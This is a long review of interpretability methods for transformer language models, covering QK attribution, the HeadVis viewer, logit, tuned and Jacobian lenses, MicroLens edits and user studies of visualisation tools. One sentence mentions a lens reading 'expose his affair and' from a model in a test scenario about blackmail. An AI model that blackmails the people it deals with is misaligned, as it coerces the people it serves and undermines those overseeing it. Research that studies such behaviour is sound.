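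Kamath and colleagues studied attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The attention pattern shows that some heads attend to the first "Sally", and QK attribution shows that these heads respond both to features for names in general and to features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

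The method also helped explain how the model answers multiple-choice questions. The attention heads involved tend to attend to anything marked as a correct answer, and they do so more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice.

One unexpected result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question.

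QK attribution explains the score between two positions, but a head may attend to a word mainly because the alternatives scored badly. Kamath and colleagues can look up those other scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attention head that seems to do one thing on chosen prompts may do something else on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a viewer that shows each head's behaviour across a large collection of text. Users can sort heads by various measures, browse the texts where a head is most active, and run QK attribution on any pair of tokens. A matching OV attribution shows which features the head reads and which it writes. The paper describes four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the easiest to the hardest to explain.

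One induction head matches sounds as well as exact words. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main feature at the query is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main feature at the key is a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head, and only the matching is looser. The attention pattern alone wouldn't show that the match is based on sound.

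Earlier work had found that the second head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of a year, so that "776" attends to "1" in 1776. When the researchers reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

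The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and both the attention patterns and the attributions suggested that the head treats all these years alike. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

**Answer selection.** The third head helps with multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it is most active contain one. Its queries and keys form a single cloud without clusters, and its attention patterns give only a vague idea of what it does. QK attribution suggests that it attends to content the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct answer, and copies it when the model is about to use it. This description also fits examples involving sentiment labels and dialogue, but different features are active in each.

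To test whether the head was doing one job or several, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through its key weights. There, the feature was close to other features for relevant content, although they are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. The researchers' best guess is that the head does one general job, but they have examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

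The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. They guessed that the head attends to items that don't belong rather than to matches. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If its attention didn't depend on the country, this would happen about 20% of the time.

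The weights partly explain why. The researchers compared country and city vectors by cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in roughly opposite directions.

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| A country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

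The head's weights therefore turn a weak resemblance between a country and its cities into a strong mismatch, which lowers their attention scores.

The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. This fits the theory, since Zambia belongs in the passage and Ivory Coast doesn't. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27, so a typical replacement would have produced most of the fall. The smaller gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is better evidence for the theory. Many of the head's other examples don't clearly fit the pattern, and some don't involve places at all.

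### Why token labels fail in the middle layers

The "a" in the Zambian passage shows why heatmaps labelled with tokens become harder to read in later layers. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head read those features, so its attention to "a" makes sense once they are visible, but the word itself does not suggest a country.

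Heads in the first layer don't have this problem, because the residual stream there contains little besides the token and its position. By the middle of a large model, many heads and MLPs have added information to it. In the small copying model, the second head needs only one added piece of information, the previous token, and the extracted program labels it. In a large model, researchers have to discover what the added information is before they can label it.

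Feature labels help, but they add uncertainty. The list of features may miss something the head uses, and a label may describe only some of the texts in which a feature is active. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model recognised the right date, because part of the computation was in the autoencoders' errors.

### More computation doesn't mean more understanding

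Computing these displays for large models is mostly an engineering problem. Software can calculate and store the about 8 billion attention weights that the largest Llama 3.1 model produces on a 1,000-token prompt. *HeadVis* prepares summary plots for every head in advance and runs QK attribution on request. Luger and colleagues have released its interface, with a demonstration covering every head in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

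Working out what the heads do is much slower. Nanda, a co-author of the study, writes in a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that nothing fundamentally broke when the team moved to Chinchilla, but that the analysis took many months of manual work. Nanda guesses that features are messy in models of every size, and therefore considers small models a good place to study them. If so, most of the extra difficulty in large models comes from having more parts to handle. However, the middle-layer heads in Claude suggest that depth also adds difficulty.

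A single head may also be the wrong thing to display. In preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced attention layers with sets of simpler features. Restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that some behaviours are spread across several heads, as features are spread across neurons in superposition. Luger and colleagues still have no confirmed example in a large language model of a behaviour that is unclear in each head but clear in several together.

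Jermyn and colleagues say their biggest remaining problem is understanding why models attend where they do. QK attribution explains this for individual pairs of tokens, but a good account of a head should also predict its attention on new text. Luger and colleagues have not yet described the answer-selection head precisely enough to test such predictions.

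## Projected logits in large language models

Since input tokens make poor labels for the middle layers of a large model, researchers often label a vector there with the words it would lead the model to produce. The simplest way to find those words is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the residual stream vector h after any layer and applies the model's last steps to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

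logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the final layer norm and U is the unembedding. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the word with the highest logit, and the cell's colour shows how high that logit is.

### Guesses that change from layer to layer

In one example, nostalgebraist ran a GPT-2 model with 48 layers on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction is first "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") and later becomes the correct "oregressive". After "175", it changes from "million" to a comma, but the next word in the abstract is "billion". The grid shows how the model's prediction develops, whether or not it is right. Predictions in the lowest rows are often nonsense, but by the middle layers the final prediction is usually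 among the top candidates.

The lens works on GPT-2 because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. This isn't guaranteed. If a model rotated its vectors at every layer, most of the grid would be noise.

The grid can also omit information. In a text that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks low until the last few layers. From grids like these, nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input tokens after the first layer. Two readers suggested comparing each layer's predictions with the input as well as the final output. In response, nostalgebraist made this comparison and also plotted each input token's rank at its own position. Many input tokens, including the first "plasma", kept fairly high ranks in the vocabulary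 of 50,257 tokens.

### A learned map for each layer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens is unreliable on several other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens also systematically favours some words. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged the lens's probability for each word over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the model's final output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

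One reason for the bias is that the logit lens treats the remaining layers as adding nothing, when their average contribution may be far from zero. Directions also gradually change their meaning from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A · h + b))

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained A and b so that the tuned lens's output matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave the actual next tokens higher probabilities. It also had much less bias. Ablating the directions that most affect the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually strong effect on the model.

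The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, because early layers already contain clues to what kind of word it will be. The paper also reports that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, A is practically the identity, and most of the tuned lens's advantage there comes from b, which is the same for every input.

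### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the learned map with a measurement of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of a final-layer vector for a small change in each number of an earlier one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers many texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the usual last steps:

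J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Because t′ includes later positions, the J-lens can also show words that the model may output at those positions.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. The unembedding uses the first as the logit for "Mars" and the second as the logit for "red", but a middle layer represents Mars as (0, 1). The logit lens labels this state "red". In a text about the colours of planets, the later layers turn a small amount of (0, 1) into the same amount of (1, 1), which raises both logits. In a text about their sizes, they turn it into (1, −1), which raises "Mars" and lowers "red". The J-lens uses the average, (1, 0), so it labels the state "Mars". This corrects for the change of coordinates between layers, and the averaging cancels the effect on "red", which depends on the context.

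One test prompt requires Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" as an intermediate step to "red". Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Matrix applied before the last steps | Top words on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | fragments such as "vah" below 58%, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | trained to match the final prediction | "red" from 38% onwards |
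| J-lens | average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the J-lens recovered that word most reliably and the tuned lens least. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful. In most layers, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It would therefore have looked worse than the earlier lenses if judged by perplexity, the measure Belrose and colleagues used for the tuned lens.

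The J-lens also needs little data or compute. The researchers computed its matrices from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but ten were enough for it to outperform the other two lenses. Once the matrices are computed, each readout takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### Swapping one idea for another

At each layer, each word has its own J-lens vector, a row of U · J(ℓ). These vectors make it possible to test a reading by editing the state. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each state contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered "6".

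On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate word for a random alternative of the same type produced the answer matching the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the edit would replace the answer directly. However, swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has worked out the answer.

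The researchers also swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked different things about them, such as a country's capital or language. The model gave the answer that matched the new word in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

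A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears whether the task is to name a famous author who wrote in that language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changes the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo in the first task, but the model still continues the text in fluent Spanish in the second.

The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about 38% and 92% of its depth, they often contain words for intermediate ideas, and after that they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. A test that didn't use the lens also found a change at about 38%. The researchers followed text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries'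 embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other, while from about 38% onwards it switched abruptly.

### Why an average can work

Each Jacobian describes small changes to one state in one text, so using an average of many Jacobians needs justification. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives one that requires few assumptions. If someone adds the same small vector at every position and the final norm's divisor stays fixed, the average change in a word's logit depends only on the average Jacobian. The word's J-lens vector is therefore the direction that raises its logit fastest on average, even if the individual Jacobians vary widely.

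This justifies using the vectors for small edits, but reading a state means multiplying the whole state by the matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem by Stein to explain when that works. If the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output. The J-lens would then give the best linear estimate of the model's average current and future final states.

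An example with a single number h shows why the distribution matters. If the later layers compute h³, the derivative is 3h². When h follows a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. When h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 because each output equals its input.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers are often much larger than the rest. They show instead that the strength of a direction v in the lens is a product:

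length of J · v = average size of v's effect × steadiness across later positions × consistency across contexts

In the Mars example, the two effects, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each have length 1.41, while their average has length 1, so the consistency is 0.71. If the effects were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the consistency would be 0 and the lens would not show the direction, however much it mattered in each text. This formula does not rely on a Gaussian assumption and shows more clearly what the lens will miss. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that detect effects that change quickly from one position to the next.

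Yan and colleagues' account still helps explain why the lens fails in early layers. On Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they estimated the errors caused by non-linear computation and non-Gaussian states, and both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. This supports the view that the lens fails in early layers at least partly because it replaces so many later ones.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. They rebuilt the lens using only the pairs with the largest Jacobians and counted the grid cells with a known intermediate word in the top ten. Across six tasks, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept the top 20% of pairs, but fell to 16.5 when they kept only the top 1%. None of these filters clearly helped on multi-hop questions.

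### Editing a single cell in MicroLens

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) turns the grid into an interactive viewer. Users can read each cell with the logit lens or the J-lens, change it, and watch the cells above and to the right update. They can swap one word's direction for another's, push the cell towards a word, or replace it with the matching cell from another prompt. An edit takes about five seconds on a laptop running Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers.

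Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma answers "Austin". These are the J-lens's top words at the last two tokens for a few layers:

| Layer | At "Dallas" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | , | Austin |
| 30 | Texas | Dallas |
| 25 | Dallas | Texas |
| 21 | Dallas | Illinois |

Looking only at the top words misses a good deal. At "Dallas", "Texas" is among the five highest-ranked words from layer 6, long before it ranks first. At "is", "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23, and "Austin" does at layer 26. Reading every cell literally would also be misleading, because "Illinois" has nothing to do with the question and may just reflect that the model is about to name a US state.

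Zahedi and colleagues tested both positions where "Texas" appears in the grid. Replacing it with "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento", and the same kind of edit worked for 92% of 40 pairs of US cities. At "is", such edits worked for at most 8% of pairs in any layer, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model therefore works out the capital from the state stored at the city's name, although the grid shows the state at both positions.

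The pattern was different for cities outside the US. In 77% of questions about these cities, the J-lens showed the capital at the last token no later than the country. The model may have memorised a direct link from city to capital.

The best direction for an edit also depends on the edit's purpose. The logit lens's direction makes the last token produce a chosen word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the J-lens's direction reaches that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. The J-lens's direction is better for changing which country the model answers about, for example to Japan when the prompt says France. At its best layer, it succeeds for 73% of country pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens's direction at the same layer. The two lenses' directions for a word have little in common until the top layers.

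The viewer can also show an answer before the model has written out its reasoning. When Gemma answered simple factual questions step by step, the J-lens ranked the final answer first at some position in the prompt for 92% of the questions Gemma got right. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure was 5%, no higher than for a plausible wrong answer. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they don't know whether the model used these early answers.

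Most of the evidence for the J-lens comes from larger models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how well their findings apply to smaller ones. The results on Gemma are encouraging, but the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2. J-lens readouts may become more informative as models grow, unlike selector matrices, which become harder to read.

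### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so an idea whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. "Blackmail" appears in the readout only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words, including some that take several tokens. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally continue, averaged the model's states at the end of these passages, and compared that average with the averages for other words. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

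That flaw is some evidence that the J-lens is more than a regression. The template lens uses the regression side of Stein's theorem, so if states were Gaussian, the two lenses should give similar results for single-token words.

A list of words also doesn't show how ideas relate to one another. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell whether the model has linked the number to the legs. Gurnee and colleagues' experimental oracle lens produces whole phrases, such as "expose his affair and" in a test scenario about blackmail. It uses two additional trained models and needs much more compute than the J-lens.

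The J-lens can also miss ordinary words. Zahedi and colleagues used J-lens edits to try to swap words in prompts that ask for an antonym or a French translation, but the edits almost always failed. Replacing the whole cell worked for 80–88% of pairs, so the cell did contain the word. The lens ranked words with many dictionary senses especially low, probably because their effects vary so much between contexts that they are lost in averaging.

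J-lens vectors account for only a small part of the residual stream. Even when about 25 of them are chosen to best approximate a state, they cover at most 10% of its variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that variance is a poor guide here, since a direction in the lens can account for any share of it. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the part of an intermediate idea that the lens captures influenced the answer far more than the much larger remainder did.

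For other tasks, the model relies on information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the readout. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If the prompt instead asks how long a line is, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

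States that only steer attention are especially hard to describe with words. For example, a state might make a later head attend to the third item in a list. It would then raise the logit of "red" if that item is "red", and of "seven" if it is "seven". The average effect over many texts is spread so thinly across the vocabulary that no word stands out. The position variables that Tang and colleagues found in their symbol-translating model work like this. Interpreting such a state requires looking at which queries and keys it matches, as QK attribution does.

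## Studies of how people read the displays

A correct display still fails if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Designers are poor judges of this because they already know what their display means, so it has to be tested on other people. Most published studies measure how much people learn from a tool or how much they like it. Far fewer test whether a display helps people predict what a model will do, although that is closer to what researchers want from it.

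### Four ways to draw the computation

Two of the tools below have been tested in controlled comparisons, and both are for people with no background in the field. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that runs the smallest GPT-2 model in the reader's browser and draws the path from input text to next-token probabilities. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid of logit lens readouts for models with up to 405 billion parameters, which run on remote servers.

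The other two have quite different designs. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) combines a grid of words with a flow diagram. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) introduces mm, a viewer that draws each matrix multiplication as a cube, with the two input matrices and the result on its faces.

| Tool | Layout | Attention heads | Details on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer | flow diagram | one at a time | exact values, by hovering |
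| PatchLens | grid of words | not shown | ten highest-ranked words, by clicking |
| InTraVisTo | grid of words and flow diagram | averaged within each layer | percentages, by hovering |
| mm | linked cubes | one at a time | exact values, by a long click |

GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a reader who looks at them one at a time in Transformer Explainer can easily miss how they work together. *HeadVis* instead summarises each head's behaviour over many texts. Averaging the heads keeps the picture small but can hide the head that matters. If 31 of a layer's 32 heads attend only to the first token and one attends only to the digit it needs to copy, the average gives the first token 97% of the attention and the digit 3%. InTraVisTo also has a filter that keeps only the strongest connections, which could remove the digit altogether.

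Similar diagrams can also mean different things. In Transformer Explainer, the width of a band is the number of dimensions in a vector, so it is the same for every input. In InTraVisTo, the width is an estimate of how much a component contributes to the prediction, based mainly on vector sizes. Someone who learned to read one diagram could easily misread the other. InTraVisTo's widths are only a rough guide, since later components may cancel a large vector.

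The mm viewer leaves out the least. Its picture of a GPT-2 head includes all six matrix multiplications from the head's input to its output, so the content the head moves appears next to its attention pattern. But many of the cells are unlabelled numbers, so a reader can follow the arithmetic without learning what any of it represents. PyTorch stresses that the attention pattern shouldn't be read in isolation and that a picture of one input may not be typical. The design is supported by demonstrations, not a user study, and Brunello and colleagues report no user study either.

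### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

To test their tool, Transformer Explainer, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but said they knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to use the tool, read a popular blog post or watch a popular video series for up to 45 minutes. Participants then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample was 90 people, 30 in each group.

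The Transformer Explainer group got 73.3% of the questions right, significantly more than either of the other groups. They did better than blog readers on how settings such as temperature affect the output, and better than video viewers on the overall architecture. Their lead over both groups on attention fell just short of statistical significance. Scores were comparatively low on MLPs, the only topic for which the tool had no interactive display.

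Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. One viewer who gave a rating of 4 out of 5 admitted that they couldn't remember the details when they took the quiz. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test. The same caution applies to an earlier survey by Cho and colleagues, in which 74% of 145 people preferred the tool to a blog post.

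The quiz result is good evidence that the tool teaches basic concepts, but Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as rushing or failing simple questions about the material they were given, which may have made the groups less comparable. They also gave the quiz straight after the session, so they don't know how much people retained. More importantly for judging the displays, the questions covered general ideas, such as what queries, keys and values do, and participants didn't have to interpret an unfamiliar attention pattern or predict an output from one.

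### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

PatchLens lets readers change a model's intermediate states as well as view them. In its main example, one prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the other names the Colosseum instead. A reader drags a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the Colosseum grid, and the software reruns the Colosseum prompt with the copied state in place. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied state contained information that can determine the answer. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

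Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a randomised study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. Participants followed a guided tutorial for one of the tools, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and gave written comments.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions right, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
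| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Comments about not understanding the display | 38% | 24% |
| Comments about trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |
| Comments about jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |

The difference in quiz scores is inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so Transformer Explainer may well teach more, while PatchLens is unlikely to be much better. Participants in the Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI, which may have raised their scores.

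PatchLens users reported clearly less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users and wrote far more prompts. They wrote more partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Still, many PatchLens users adapted the tutorial's examples to their own questions. One user saw a prompt about a favourite colour that the model had never been told, then asked about a favourite pet and their mother's name.

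The comments suggest that the tools are difficult for different reasons. PatchLens users avoided most of the jargon because the tool turns the model's states into words, but they had to navigate a large grid. More of them had trouble understanding its rows, layers and cells, although these percentages come from short answers and the difference could be due to chance.

This quiz didn't test whether people could read the display either. It asked, for example, whether a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is a record of its internal steps. (The explanation is newly generated text.) One question mentioned the model's weights, a term the PatchLens tutorial doesn't use, and that question accounts for a quarter of the difference in scores.

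Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lincroft and colleagues, tested interactive articles on four topics and found that they improved understanding of three. Scores fell on the fourth, language models, but they also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the article may not have caused the drop.

### Common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake the word in a logit lens cell for the model's next output. In the Eiffel Tower example, the readout at "Tower" in layer 20 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The next word in the prompt is "is", and the final answer is "Paris". Copying the state from this cell into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer there to "Paris". So the top word, "France", is neither the next word at that position nor the answer that the state helps to produce. Lincroft and colleagues warn against this misreading but didn't measure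 how often people make it.

Other difficulties came up in an earlier workshop, where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a smaller Llama model. Ten of the students were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the grid with the residual stream. They were also confused to find a prediction at every position in the prompt, because a chatbot shows only its finished reply. In a later pilot of PatchLens with ten other students, some overlooked the cell that contains the model's actual prediction.

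Users can also struggle to tell what a single example establishes. One workshop participant tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model finally predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This looks like a gender stereotype, but the participant was rightly unsure whether it reflected the model's general behaviour. Failed interventions can also confuse beginners, who may think the tool is broken when a patch leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher would conclude that the relevant information is probably elsewhere.

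Even experienced people can read too much into a display. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that machine learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for purposes the tools didn't support. Schuff and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary users thought highlighted words had caused a prediction when the model hadn't relied on them. Both studies concern displays of how much each input matters, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read pictures of a transformer's internal states.

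Brunello and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the grid, the correct digit, 8, appeared in an MLP's output a few layers before the end, at the position where the model wrote 3. The flow diagram gave that MLP 1.7% of the flow, compared with at least 1.8% for others in the same layer. Brunello and colleagues suggested that the model had computed the right digit and then lost it, which is plausible but goes further than the evidence supports.

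They tested this by inserting the vector for 8 into the model's state before the mistake. The model then wrote 432348313, which has the 8 in the right place but an extra 3 at the end. But inserting an 8 would probably make the model more likely to write 8 whether or not it had already computed the digit. A better test would remove the 8 from MLP outputs on similar problems that the model gets right, and check whether it starts to make mistakes. The gap between 1.7% and 1.8% is also too small to interpret without knowing how these shares vary on correct answers.

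### Do doctors find highlighted attention helpful?

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which five experts in medicine, not AI, each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a type for each article, and the interface showed the model's attention to each word as background colour, text brightness or the length of a bar under the word. A fourth version showed plain text.

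The experts gave the highlighted words low ratings for helpfulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, bars averaged about 1.6 to 1.8 across the four main types of article, while the best average ratings for colour or brightness were about 2.1 to 2.6. The model's stated probability for its suggestion had an average rating above 4. Bars were the least popular and most frustrating option, although designers usually recommend them because people can compare lengths accurately. Plain text was the least frustrating, perhaps because the experts were used to it.

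The low ratings could be due to the attention weights rather than how they were drawn. The weights came from the model's last layer and were averaged over all its heads, so they may have had little to do with the label it predicted. Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether highlighting made the experts' own labels more accurate. The study had only five participants, so their preferences may not be typical.

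### Can readers predict what a model will do?

A stricter test is to ask people to predict a model's output, with and without an explanation. Researchers call the result simulatability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing people on inputs they haven't seen and comparing them with others who had no explanation. It also suggests asking them to find the cause of an error or propose a fix. It warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in other fields, or the reverse.

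Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) provides a careful design for testing whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants first studied 16 examples of a model's predictions without explanations and predicted its output on new inputs. They then saw explanations and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. In another version, they saw the model's prediction for one input and predicted its output after a small change to that input. Because a good model is usually right, Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer to the task.

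In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), none of the explanations helped people predict the output of either a simple linear model or a classifier based on BERT. Participants also tried to edit a text to make the model less confident. Those who had seen how strongly the model weighted particular words did this better, even when the explanations were no longer available. So an explanation can teach people something useful that a prediction test doesn't detect. However, these explanations showed the importance of words, not intermediate variables.

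Human studies are expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted another model's answers to altered questions, and more fluent explanations didn't necessarily improve its predictions. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make predictions without using the explanation, so its score may be a poor guide to whether the explanation would help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, but it tests a model's own verbal explanations rather than visual displays.

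*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports experiments on how well people understand individual units in different image models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. It is unclear whether the same is true of attention patterns or projected logits in language models.

A non-exhaustive search found no controlled studies in which experts used attention patterns, selector matrices or projected logits to predict a language model's behaviour on new inputs. Interpretability researchers often test their own interpretations of these displays on new inputs, but usually without a comparison group that hasn't seen the displays.

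Such a study would be fairly easy to run on small models, but researchers would have to choose the inputs carefully. Anyone who can sort a list can predict what an accurate sorting model will write, with or without a heatmap. The test would therefore have to include inputs that the model gets wrong, or changes to the model itself. The histogram program that answers six when given seven 4s would be a good case. One group could read its code while another saw only examples of its answers, and both could then predict its answer for seven 4s. With the clickable programs extracted from trained models, researchers could ask participants which answers would change if a particular line were deleted.
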